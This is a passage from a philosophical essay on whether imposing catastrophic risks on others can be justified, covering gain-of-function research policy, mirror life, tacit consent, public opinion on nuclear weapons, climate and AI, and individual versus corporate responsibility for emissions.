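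A later estimate falls between the two but is much closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that the consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an American accident with such research at between 0.002% and 0.1%. That estimate covers the whole country's work, so it implies a risk per laboratory lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures but still thousands of times higher than Fouchier's. The 1.4 million deaths at the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range also seems unrealistic as an average, since it assumes a virus that is very contagious and kills 60% of those it infects.

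### Is the research worth the risk?

Fouchier pointed out that natural flu pandemics come about once every 30 years, so the next one is much more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. That alone doesn't justify the research, just as the risk from asteroids doesn't justify running a collider. But flu research might make natural pandemics less harmful, while a collider does nothing about asteroids. One pandemic every 30 years is a yearly chance of about 3%. If American experiments add 0.1 percentage points to that chance, Gryphon's highest figure, they would need to reduce the harm from natural pandemics by about 3% to offset the added risk, assuming that a laboratory pandemic would be no worse than a natural one. If they add 0.002 percentage points, a reduction of less than 0.1% would be enough.

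That is a low standard for useful research, so much depends on whether this research is useful. Lipsitch and Inglesby doubted that it was, because nobody had ever identified a pandemic flu strain before it caused a pandemic, and the same genetic change can have different effects in different viruses. The CDC did send teams to Cambodia partly because H5N1 viruses there had changes that the ferret studies had identified. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that nobody knew whether this had led to better decisions. They also argued that the research should be compared with other uses of the same money, such as safer flu research or better vaccines, rather than with doing nothing.

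Their 2015 reply also raised a problem for Fouchier. If viruses adapted to ferrets are mostly harmless to people, the experiments are less dangerous, but they are also less useful for identifying which viruses threaten people. If only a quarter of the altered strains were dangerous, the risk would fall by three quarters, but three out of four warnings based on them would be false alarms. Fouchier also valued the experiments as basic science, but that is a weaker reason for endangering everyone than preventing a pandemic.

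Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) made the moral argument explicit in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They applied the Nuremberg Code, which American judges wrote in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners. They read the Code as allowing an experiment to put human lives at risk only if its humanitarian benefits are large enough and nobody can obtain them more safely. The Code's first rule requires consent from the people experimented on, but no flu researcher could get consent from everyone a pandemic might reach. That leaves the test of benefits and safer alternatives, which is close to Steigleder's demand for a sufficient reason. It usefully adds that a reason is insufficient if there is a safer way to get the same benefit.

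### From review to prohibition

The funding pause ended in December 2017. Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) then reviewed proposals to create or strengthen possible pandemic pathogens before NIH paid for them, under a framework the White House had recommended that January. They later approved new work by both Fouchier and Kawaoka, and the public learned of the approvals from journalists in 2019.

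The reviews were largely secret and applied only to government-funded research, and both weaknesses soon became obvious. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research* describes a 2022 controversy over a Boston University study, which the university said fell outside the rules because it had no federal funding.

After the Covid pandemic, which some people suspected was caused by a laboratory leak, the Biden administration expanded the reviews. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports that the May 2024 policy covered more experiments, though fewer than an earlier proposal would have. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus but was disappointed that the public would still not get detailed information about risky projects.

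In an executive order on 5 May 2025, a day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump told agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the government had a stricter policy. According to PolicyRisk, the order also cut funding for risky work in certain foreign countries, and violators could lose federal grants for up to five years. NIH suspended 40 projects.

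The replacement took more than a year. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), released on 28 July 2026, bars federal funding for research that is intended or substantially likely to do any of seven things:

- make a biological agent more harmful
- weaken immunity or vaccines against it
- help it resist treatment or escape detection
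- make it hardier or easier to spread
- change which species or tissues it can infect
- make people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreate an extinct agent

The ban applies only if the result could seriously harm society, for instance by overwhelming hospitals. Earlier rules covered a limited list of pathogens, but this one depends on the possible consequences, so it could cover any pathogen (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). If an experiment might fall into a banned category, a new board must review it before an agency can fund it.

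### The dispute over the 2026 policy

In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), its director, Jay Bhattacharya, called the policy the first explicit prohibition on such research. The best argument for the policy is that it makes review more independent. Bhattacharya has written that funding agencies will no longer assess their own work. The new board must publish its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report each year on its recommendations. It may also check up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declare that their work isn't dangerous. The board isn't fully independent, since the funding agencies set it up, government officials sit on it and the agencies make the final decision. But it is more independent than the arrangements at CERN or Brookhaven, where critics of the colliders complained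 that the laboratories chose their own safety reviewers.

Many scientists object to the policy's wording. Lipsitch, who has argued for tighter rules for over a decade, said the ways officials might apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) also quotes Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, who thinks the government intended to discourage infectious disease research in general.

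The text gives them some grounds for complaint. Its opening describes research that nobody should do "in any circumstance", but a footnote to the ban tells readers to weigh the benefits of work that could lead to new medicines. A biologist could reasonably wonder whether a large benefit makes a banned experiment acceptable. As Gronvall pointed out, researchers also have to predict the very results their experiments are meant to discover. If an experiment unexpectedly falls under the ban, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. They can lose federal funding for up to five years if they fail to recognise and report it, so many will probably avoid even experiments that only might be banned.

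The suspended projects show how that caution might hold up research that is unlikely to cause a pandemic. According to *Science*'s news story on the policy, about half of the 40 projects involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, so few experts expect it to cause a sudden pandemic. NIH also stopped some antibody studies that didn't use live pathogens. The suspensions date from the 2025 order, and the new policy left them in force until its review board and the agencies' detailed rules were ready. Defenders of the policy can say that the board will be able to clear harmless work.

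Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, mostly in poor countries. Zambia has one of the highest rates, so the Zambian farmer could lose as well as gain from this kind of restraint. Nobody asked Zambians about the experiments or about stopping tuberculosis research. A ban on a few flu experiments might be easy to justify to them, but a ban that delays a better tuberculosis drug would need a much stronger reason.

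Other critics want safer research instead of less of it. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology argues the government should invest in facilities and training. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) quotes a hospital infection specialist who believes that ending the studies would weaken the main defence against new diseases. In October NIH revived a research network on emerging diseases but banned it from searching for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers say the ban conflicts with the network's purpose, according to the news summary in SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026).

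Better training is a good idea, but it doesn't settle whether the most dangerous experiments are worth doing. Lipsitch and Inglesby supported research on deadly pathogens in general and called the experiments they opposed a tiny part of it. The case for banning only that part would have been strong, and most objections to the 2026 policy are about its breadth.

### Mirror life

The same policy denies funding for mirror organisms, which nobody can yet make. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror organism would be a microbe built from the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators recognise their targets largely by shape, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium, which could then spread through people, animals and crops.

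In December 2024, 38 scientists published an article in *Science* calling on researchers not to create mirror organisms unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror cells. The group thought the technology was at least a decade away. It did not oppose research on individual mirror molecules, which might make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The 2026 policy likewise names the creation of mirror organisms, but not research on mirror molecules, in a footnote to the first of its seven categories.

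When the policy appeared, no government had passed a law against mirror life, and *Science* reported that some scientists thought a ban was premature. The danger is still theoretical, but a ban disrupts little while nobody can make such an organism. It would disrupt more once laboratories had staff, grants and perhaps products that depended on the work. Mirror life gave scientists a rare chance to refuse a technology before anyone had much to lose. Biologists raised the alarm about the ferret experiments only after two teams had finished them, and at Asilomar they were deciding how to resume work that many of them were eager to do.

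### A precedent with narrow limits

Anyone arguing from precedent that humanity accepts catastrophic risks has to explain these cases as well as the nuclear arsenals. Scientists gave up experiments, and a government withheld money, largely because an accident could kill people who had nothing to do with the work. During the 2014 pause, officials held back new funding while they studied the risks, without waiting for opponents to prove the work too dangerous. The International Court of Justice took the opposite approach to nuclear weapons, treating them as lawful unless a rule prohibited them.

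The restraint was also fairly easy. In 2017 only 14 laboratories in the world were making highly lethal bird flu viruses more contagious among mammals. Stopping them ended some scientists' projects, but it didn't leave a country open to invasion or its people without heating. The cases are therefore good evidence that people will restrain a dangerous activity when few of them depend on it, but much weaker evidence that they would restrain one that armies or whole economies rely on.

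Most of the restraint also applied only to public money. Fouchier had support from the European Union as well as NIH, so the US government could cut off only part of his funding. The 2026 policy requires institutions that receive federal research grants to report dangerous work they do with other money, but its drafters acknowledged that stopping all such research in the United States would take a new law. The policy also lets researchers design new pathogens on a computer, provided they don't make them and no foreign entity of concern is involved.

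American rules on this research changed in 2014, 2017, 2024, 2025 and 2026. Some revision is reasonable as biologists learn more about the risks. But the changes also followed elections and a pandemic. Another president could reverse the latest one without asking Congress, so people in other countries have no assurance that the protection will last.

People abroad also have no part in deciding whether such experiments go ahead. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, found no international rules for making that decision, and there is still no binding treaty. The 2026 policy encourages research institutions to put local residents on their review committees, as Cambridge did with its panel fifty years ago. It makes no similar provision for people abroad, although a pandemic would reach them too. Its stated aims are to protect Americans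 and national security. A safer laboratory in Wisconsin also benefits foreigners, but the policy does not recognise any obligation to provide them with that protection.

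## Does living with a risk count as consenting to it?

Hardly anyone outside the laboratories had a say in the flu experiments, and most of humanity has no say over warheads or power stations either. Yet people go on paying taxes that buy missiles, filling their cars with petrol and asking chatbots for advice. Someone defending these risks could argue that this is enough consent, because people show what they accept by how they live.

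### Reading consent from behaviour

John Locke made the classic version of this argument in 1689. He thought governments rested on consent, but hardly anyone had expressly agreed to be governed. His solution was tacit consent, which people give by owning land in a country, lodging there or travelling on its roads. According to *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (Simmons, 1979), Locke thought such acts always counted as consent, whatever the person intended, and that simply being in the territory was enough. By the same reasoning, people who go on living in a world with nuclear weapons have accepted them.

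The American engineer Chauncey Starr gave the idea a statistical form in 1969. He argued in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* that society reaches acceptable balances of benefit and harm by trial, error and correction. If so, accident records show how much risk people accept. Economists call this a revealed preference because it is inferred from what people do rather than what they say.

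Starr compared the risk of death per hour of various activities with the yearly dollar value of each activity to the average participant. He reported that the public accepts about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones with the same benefit. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. They appeared to judge whether a risk was acceptable by comparing it with the death rate from disease.

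These results make a global risk harder to defend. Disease killed roughly one American in a hundred each year. If people tolerate about that much risk from voluntary activities and a thousandth as much from involuntary ones, the limit for an involuntary risk is about 1 in 100,000 a year. A 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a century is about 1 in 1,000 a year, a hundred times the limit. A defender could reply that AI's benefits will be enormous, and that under the cube rule a benefit only 4.6 times larger would justify a hundred times the risk.

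But the cube rule is unreliable. Otway and Cohen (1975) reanalysed Starr's data in *Revealed Preferences*. Part of his evidence was that miners in more dangerous jobs earned more, but most of a miner's wage is payment for the work, not the danger. After Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for basic pay, risk rose roughly in proportion to the remaining pay. Starr's curve for involuntary risks had only four points: cars, airliners, electricity and natural disasters. He had placed natural disasters arbitrarily, since they have no benefits, and without them the curve suggested that risk rose with something like the sixth power of the benefit. To justify a hundred times the risk, the benefit would have to be about twice as large under a sixth-power rule, but a hundred times as large under a proportional one.

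The lines Otway and Cohen fitted to voluntary and involuntary risks also crossed, so the ratio between the two was not fixed at 1,000. They acknowledged that Starr had attached proper caveats to his results, which people who cited him often left out.

The main problem is that accident records don't show whether people accept a risk or are stuck with it, and better data would not solve this. Starr even applied his method to the Vietnam War, and found that society as a whole seemed to see its risk as similar to that of disease, although many of the soldiers were conscripts and huge crowds were protesting against the war. His assumption about trial and error also fails for a global catastrophe, since the first error might leave nobody to correct it.

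### Asking people instead

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly what risks they would accept. Their 76 participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses. The list they considered had 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, handguns and nuclear power. Some participants rated the benefits and others the risks. Everyone then said whether each activity was acceptable at its current level of risk, needed to be safer or could be riskier, and by how much. The researchers told participants to treat a risk as acceptable if reducing it would not be worth the cost.

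Participants judged that an activity should be safer in half of cases, that its risk was acceptable in 40% and that it could be riskier in 10%. They saw little relationship between the activities' current risks and benefits, but one would expect a relationship if society had already balanced the two. Starr was partly right, though, because participants were willing to accept somewhat more risk from activities they considered more beneficial.

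Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, concluded from this and later surveys that people are dissatisfied with how markets and regulators balance risks and benefits. They also found that voluntariness was only one of several influences on what people accept. Others included familiarity, control, fairness and whether an accident could kill many people at once.

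Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013 and got different answers. This time, 66% of the judgments were that a risk was acceptable and only 26% that the activity should be safer. Both samples were small and non-random. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that many of the activities had actually become safer, which would fit Starr's idea that society corrects its errors. So people may well accept most of the everyday risks they live with.

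They probably don't extend that tolerance to global risks. Neither study covered nuclear weapons, climate change or AI, but in 2013 participants rated nuclear power the most dreaded, least voluntary and least controllable of the 30 items, and on average wanted it to be about two and a half times safer. They would presumably rate nuclear war at least as badly on all three. Slovic and colleagues found that the more people dread a hazard, the more they want it reduced and strictly regulated.

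### The passenger who wakes at sea

David Hume thought Locke's argument from residence was absurd, because a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on each day's wages can't freely choose to leave the country. In *Of the Original Contract*, Hume compares this peasant to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man doesn't consent to the captain's authority by staying on board, since he would drown if he left. Hume wrote that implied consent is possible only where someone "imagines, that the matter depends on his choice".

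But silence is sometimes consent. Simmons imagines a chairman who announces that next week's board meeting will be on Tuesday and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, the members have agreed to come on Tuesday. Their silence counts only if they know that their consent is in question, have a definite period in which to object, and know how to object and when the period ends. Objecting must also be reasonably easy and not have terrible consequences, so silence would not be consent if the chairman asked objectors to cut off an arm.

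To consent to a risk, people must first know about it. Nearly everyone knows that nuclear weapons exist, but far fewer know that a distant war could starve them. In January 2023 researchers at Cambridge University surveyed 3,000 people in Britain and the United States, and only 3% of the British and 7.5% of the Americans said they had heard of nuclear winter through recent media or culture. Gallup surveys from 2007 and 2008 suggest that about 40% of the world's adults had never heard of climate change, though far more people have heard of it now. People may also know about a danger but badly misjudge its size. According to figures reproduced in *Lesson 2 Background Notes*, members of the League of Women Voters guessed that smoking killed 6,900 Americans a year, when the technical estimate was 150,000. With AI, even experts disagree widely about how dangerous it is.

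No one has given the world a definite opportunity to object. A committee of British ministers decided in January 1947 to build an atomic bomb, and Parliament didn't hear of it until May 1948. There was never a deadline for objecting to coal, and AI companies don't set one before they train a new model. Citizens of democracies can protest and vote, but nobody has told them that failing to do so will count as agreement.

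Refusing is harder in some places than others. Joining a march is easy in London but could be fatal in Pyongyang. But people could refuse the risk itself only by going somewhere it couldn't reach, and no such place exists for climate change or superintelligence. New Zealand might be one of the better places to survive a nuclear winter, but it wouldn't admit everyone who wanted to come. Simmons notes that emigrants also have to leave behind their homes, families and friends, which are often what they value most.

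Puryear (2019), in *Consent by Residence*, thinks critics like Simmons require too much for consent. At a port in Barbados, he saw a sign saying that anyone who entered the terminal consented to a search. He went in to get to the town, not to consent, but he had consented all the same. Puryear argues that people can consent without intending to, and even without knowing it, as long as they should have known.

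This is probably right about intention, but in Barbados there was a sign, whereas nobody could reasonably expect a Zambian farmer to know that staying on Earth counts as accepting Russian and American missiles. Puryear's theory is also about what a state may do to its own residents. It might help to show that people in France have accepted the French arsenal, but it doesn't cover the farmer, who lives elsewhere.

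Puryear also argues that people can stay somewhere voluntarily even if they are unable to leave. In Locke's own example, a man wakes up in a locked room with someone he has been longing to see, and is happy to stay. Similarly, Hume's passenger may like the ship. But we can't tell that from his still being on board, so we would have to ask him.

Other defenders of tacit consent make it depend more directly on evidence. *Tacit consent and political legitimacy* (Cíbik 2022) defines it as the absence of active dissent rather than as residence, and *Locke, Simmons, and Consent* (Davis 2017) treats it as a reasonable presumption that can be rebutted. On either view, protests count as evidence against consent. About a million people gathered in New York in June 1982 to oppose the nuclear arms race, and millions joined the climate strikes of September 2019. But most people have never marched against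 either danger, so surveys are a better guide to what they think.

### What people say about global risks

The most extensive evidence is on climate change. For a study by the economist Peter Andre and colleagues, Gallup surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries in 2021 and 2022. Of those surveyed, 89% said their government should do more to fight global warming, and 69% said they would contribute 1% of their household income every month to fight it.

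People can easily say yes to these questions, because the first doesn't mention a cost and answering the second doesn't commit anyone to paying. About 48% of the Americans in the survey said they would give 1% of their income, which is around $60 a month for a typical household. But in a 2023 AP-NORC poll, only 38% of Americans were willing to pay an extra $1 a month for energy to combat climate change. People may object more to a charge on their bills than to a contribution they imagine making freely. Either way, the Gallup results are good evidence that people want less warming, but they don't reliably show how much people would give up to get it.

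Andre and colleagues also found that people underestimated one another's willingness to give. On average, they thought only 43% of their compatriots would give 1% of their income. This makes silence even harder to interpret, since people may keep quiet because they think they are in a minority. Hume noticed the same thing about usurpers, who are safe as long as their discontented followers don't know one another's intentions.

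The broadest survey on nuclear weapons dates from 2008, when WorldPublicOpinion.org, an American-run polling project, asked about 19,000 people in 21 countries whether they favoured an agreement under which all nuclear-armed countries would eliminate their weapons on a timetable and every country would be monitored. On average, 76% were in favour, including majorities in the United States, Russia, China, India, Britain, France and Israel. In Pakistan, supporters only narrowly outnumbered opponents. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 Americans whether the development of nuclear weapons had made the world safer. 10% thought it had, while 69% thought it had made the world less safe.

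The 2008 question assumed that all countries would disarm together and that inspectors could detect cheating. People who want disarmament on those terms may still want their own country to have nuclear weapons while others do. In a Chicago Council survey of 1,500 South Koreans in December 2021, 71% wanted their country to build its own. But when a government-funded institute in Seoul asked a similar question in 2023 and then described possible consequences, such as economic sanctions, support fell from 60% to below 40%. People want protection from their enemies, but their answers depend a great deal on which alternatives and costs the pollster mentions.

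Surveys about superhuman AI are newer and come mostly from rich countries. In a January 2025 YouGov survey of 2,344 British adults, 60% supported a ban on developing AI smarter than humans. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that autumn, 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The Future of Life Institute, which commissioned the American survey, campaigns against building superintelligence. The 64% includes both people who would never allow the technology and people who would accept it once it was proven safe.

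Wording also affected support in April 2023, when American pollsters asked about a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, which a group of technology leaders had just proposed. Support ranged from 51% to 69%, but even the lowest figure was about twice the share who were opposed.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement does not say how anyone would measure buy-in, or whether Americans could give it on behalf of everyone else.

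Simmons distinguishes approving of something from consenting to it, which is an act. A patient who tells a pollster that heart surgery is good has not authorised a surgeon to operate. Similarly, even a survey in which 90% of people welcomed superintelligence would not give a company permission to build it. Surveys can still undermine the claim that people already accept these risks, and most surveys do.

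### Does using a product count?

AI companies might seem to have better evidence of consent, because people choose to use their products. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. In *Objection 1*, Sigal Samuel argues that this popularity doesn't prove people consent to what the companies are doing, because many users know little about the technology's downsides, such as the energy it consumes, and some feel they have no choice. Samuel herself, for example, stays on the social network X only because it seems important for her work as a journalist.

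These points don't apply to the many people who understand chatbots fairly well and use them because they like them. It would be condescending to say that these people haven't consented to anything. Samuel's better argument is that their consent is limited. Someone who uses AI to translate a letter has agreed to the translation, and perhaps to the chance that it will be bad, but has not thereby agreed to the construction of a machine that surpasses humans at everything.

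The companies could answer that subscriptions help pay for more powerful models, and that many customers know this. Customers who believe the next model could be catastrophic probably have some responsibility for funding it. But contributing to a risk isn't the same as permitting it. Suppose a passenger hires a taxi and the driver starts racing other taxis through the town. The fare pays for the petrol, but the passenger only agreed to be driven somewhere. The race also depends on the other drivers, with whom the passenger has no agreement.

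If a billion people use AI, about seven billion have not even chosen to use it, and a catastrophe could kill them too. Users cannot consent on their behalf, just as people who fly cannot consent for an Amish farmer who lives under the flight path.

The argument from use looks stronger for fossil fuels, since nearly everyone burns some and drivers add directly to the danger. A driver who demanded that other people stop driving would be a hypocrite, but that is an objection about fairness and doesn't show that the driver consented to the risk. Simmons makes a similar point about Locke, arguing that people who enjoy the benefits of government may owe something in return, but that accepting benefits isn't a way of agreeing to anything. Fairness also limits what drivers owe. They have no duty to put up with unlimited warming, and can reasonably vote for a government that would restrict everyone's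 emissions, including their own.

### Can voters consent for everyone?

Voting in an election comes closer to consent than living in a country or shopping does, because the state asks people to choose and acts on the result. Davis reads Locke as holding that people give express consent to government chiefly by seeking to vote. Simmons disagrees, because the average voter does not intend to consent to anything. A vote could still authorise a particular risk if that risk were clearly at stake in the election.

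Living with a risk seldom counts as consenting to it. The British general election of 1983 was one of the few in which a major party promised to give up nuclear weapons. Labour made that promise and won 28% of the vote, while the Conservatives, who wanted to keep the weapons, won 42%. Voters had a real chance to refuse the risk, and the result is some evidence that they preferred to keep the deterrent. But Labour also promised to leave the European Community, and Britain had recently won the Falklands War under the Conservatives, so nobody can tell from the result how many people were voting about nuclear weapons.

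A referendum avoids this problem because people vote on one question at a time. In 1962, 65% of Swiss voters rejected a ban on nuclear weapons in their country. The next year, 62% rejected a proposal to require a popular vote before the army could acquire such weapons, so they turned down the chance to make that decision themselves. But Swiss women couldn't vote in national referendums until 1971. Hume had made the same complaint about Athens. He wrote that no law there was passed with the votes of even a tenth of the people who had to obey it, including women, slaves and foreigners.

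Votes also go out of date. Most people alive today were born after 1963, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that our ancestors could not have been authorised to consent for us. A government that relied on voters' consent to a continuing risk would have to ask them again from time to time and be able to stop if they said no.

Samuel quotes Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, an American polling and advocacy group, as saying that voters shouldn't settle the details of policy but are the right people to say what direction society should take. This is a sensible answer to people who think the public knows too little about AI to decide such things. Whether to build superhuman AI is a question about society's direction, although voters would need a fair account of the risks before they answered it.

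No national vote can include the foreigners who would share the danger. In 2016 Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, said the company was planning to let much of the world elect representatives to a new governance board, but OpenAI has never held that election. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* quotes his remark and complains that OpenAI and Anthropic have never asked the public whether it wants their chatbots. Both companies have consulted some members of the public. In 2023, for instance, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow, but not whether anyone should build superintelligence.

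## Does it matter whether many people or few create the risk?

A motorist and an AI company can both add to a danger that the rest of the world never agreed to. The motorist adds almost nothing, but the company might cause a catastrophe more or less by itself. A risk has diffuse authorship if it is the sum of very many small acts, and concentrated authorship if it comes from a few identifiable decision-makers. If small emitters are blameless only because each of them adds so little to the risk, emissions are not a precedent for a company that creates a large risk on its own.

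Billions of people contribute to climate change by burning fuel, more than in any of the other cases so far. Perhaps a few hundred laboratories work with pathogens that could start a pandemic, though far fewer do the riskiest experiments. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and a handful of companies build frontier AI. A single laboratory ran each of the colliders.

More people may come to share in creating AI risk. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort imagined disasters that kill nearly everyone by who intends the killing: states, institutions, individuals, AI systems or nobody. In their story of a disaster nobody intends, people hand over more and more work and political power to machines, until covering farmland with solar panels pays better than growing food and most people starve. A firm that replaced its clerks with chatbots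 would contribute to that disaster much as a motorist contributes to climate change.

### The Sunday drive

The best-known defence of the small emitter is Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's *It's Not My Fault* (2005), in which the philosopher imagines driving a sport utility vehicle that uses a lot of petrol on a sunny Sunday, just for fun. He goes through a series of moral principles and finds none that would oblige an individual to cut emissions. He argues that climate change will happen without this drive, and that the drive would do no harm without everyone else's emissions. He compares it to pouring a quart of water into a river that is about to flood anyway.

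In *It's Not My Fault* he denies only that the driver has broken an obligation. He allows that staying at home would be morally better, and that people who regularly waste fuel should perhaps feel guilty. He thinks governments have the obligation to deal with climate change.

Derek Parfit's 1984 thought experiment, the Harmless Torturers, challenges the view that small contributions are innocent. At first, each of 1,000 torturers turns up a different victim's machine by 1,000 notches. Later, each presses a button that turns up all 1,000 victims' machines by one notch. Every victim suffers the same agony as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. As the New Statesman points out, a prosecutor could no longer accuse any of them of perceptibly hurting a particular victim. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people,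 even if it makes no perceptible difference on its own.

Parfit's example shows that the Sunday drive's small effect isn't enough to make it right. It doesn't show that the drive is wrong, because drivers often have a good reason for driving, while the torturers have no decent reason for pressing the button.

Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, attacks the reasoning behind the torturers' defence. In his example, a machine inflicts pain on one victim at a level from 0, which is painless, to 1,000, which is horrible. The defence assumes that going up one level never makes the victim worse off, and that an act guaranteed not to make the victim worse off is permissible. Suppose someone sets the machine by drawing a number from 0 to 999 at random, and you can then add one level. On those assumptions you may add it, because the extra level does no harm whichever number was drawn.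 But adding it replaces a 1-in-1,000 chance of no pain with a 1-in-1,000 chance of the worst pain, and leaves the chances of all the levels in between the same. That is plainly worse for the victim, so at least one of the assumptions must be false.

John Broome, a philosopher who worked on an IPCC report, replies to philosophers like Sinnott-Armstrong that each person's emissions may do harm and certainly do expected harm (Broome 2024, *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024*). Suppose that every 4,000th tonne of carbon dioxide led to a death. A person who emits one tonne probably kills nobody, but they don't know where the count stands, so they take a 1-in-4,000 chance of killing someone.

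*The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson 2018) argues that the expected effect of a single act can be much smaller than the average effect. For example, a supermarket that throws away unsold chicken may not change its orders when one customer becomes a vegetarian. This is a good objection where a buffer like the supermarket's surplus absorbs one person's choice, but the atmosphere has no such buffer. Broome argues that the harm from accumulated emissions is roughly proportional to their quantity, so an extra tonne should do about as much harm as the average one.

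### One American's share

In 2011 the philosopher John Nolt estimated the harm caused by an average American's lifetime greenhouse gas emissions. He calculated that an average American born in 1960 would be responsible for about one two-billionth of the greenhouse gases causing climate change by 2040. He assumed that climate change would kill or severely harm two billion people over the next thousand years. Multiplying the two figures, he held the average American responsible for the death or severe suffering of one person, or perhaps two if more people suffer than he assumed.

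Kawall (2011, *Future Harms and Current Offspring*) compares the claim that each emitter has killed a particular person to treating a diluted poison as a full dose. Giving one person a lethal dose is murder, but dividing that dose among two billion people would hurt hardly anyone. Kawall admits that the analogy is imperfect, because other people are emitting too. If two billion poisoners each did this, every victim would receive a full dose. The objection works against that claim, but not against the weaker one that each emitter has added to the danger.

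More recent estimates use climate and mortality models. *The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler, 2021) estimates that if the world warmed by 4.1°C, every additional 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 would cause one extra death from heat or cold by 2100. The average American emits 1,276 tonnes in a lifetime.

| Estimate | Harm it counts | Warming or response it assumes | Harm from one average American's lifetime emissions |
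|---|---|---|---|
| Nolt | Deaths and severe suffering over 1,000 years | Two billion victims | 1 person |
| Bressler | Deaths from heat and cold, 2020–2100 | 4.1°C by 2100 | 0.29 deaths |
| Bressler | Deaths from heat and cold, 2020–2100 | 2.4°C by 2100 | 0.14 deaths |
| Broome | Years of life lost | Very weak action on climate | 6–7 years |
| Broome | Years of life lost | Moderately strong action | About half a year |

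UNEP expects 2.8°C of warming under current policies, which is between Bressler's two scenarios but closer to the lower one. The figures are very uncertain, and they are calculated as if a lifetime's emissions all happened in 2020. At the low end of Bressler's range, emitting an extra tonne saves lives, presumably because milder winters prevent more deaths than hotter summers cause.

The expected harm from a single drive is much smaller. *A "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" for Climate Change?* uses Nolt's estimate to calculate that a 25-mile trip in an inefficient petrol car, which emits about 14 kilograms of carbon dioxide, does as much expected harm as ruining a stranger's afternoon, or taking a 1 in 100,000 chance of ruining a life. Bressler's central figures imply that the same trip's emissions have a chance of between about 1 in 700,000 and 1 in 300,000 of killing someone. American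 traffic kills about one person for every 80 million miles driven, so the chance of a fatal crash on the trip is about 1 in 3 million. If Bressler's figures are roughly right, the trip's emissions are more likely than a crash to kill someone else.

So Sinnott-Armstrong's driver does impose a risk on others, and pleasure is a fairly weak reason for doing so. But the risk is similar in size to many that people impose on one another every day. A commuter who has no bus to take has a much better reason, and Kawall points out that an American who tried to live with almost no emissions might lose their job and decent health care. He thinks such people would do best to press for changes that reduce everyone's emissions, while also cutting their own.

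### The companies that sell the fuel

Emissions look less diffuse if we count the companies that extract the fuel instead of the people who burn it. InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update*, published in January 2026, traces 80% of 2024 carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement to 166 producers. More than half came from 32 of them, down from 38 five years earlier. Twenty-two companies account for over a third of these emissions since 1750.

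States wholly or mostly owned the ten largest fossil fuel producers in 2024. Saudi Aramco was the largest, with 4.3% of the world's fossil fuel carbon emissions. ExxonMobil, the largest investor-owned company, had 1.6%. According to Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies*, the countries that controlled 17 of the top 20 producers opposed a plan for phasing out fossil fuels at the UN climate conference in Brazil. Whether public ownership gives a producer more right to endanger others is a separate question.

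Nearly 90% of the emissions in the database come from customers burning the products, so the database counts a tonne from a commuter's exhaust under the oil company. This is defensible because the company and the commuter can both be responsible for the same tonne. But customers get most of the use of the fuel, so the companies aren't imposing the risk only for their own benefit.

The carbon dioxide from Aramco's 2024 output is too much to compare to a quart of water poured into a river. By Bressler's central estimates, it would cause about 180,000 to 370,000 deaths by 2100, unless other producers would have sold the same fuel in Aramco's place.

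### A farmer sues a power company

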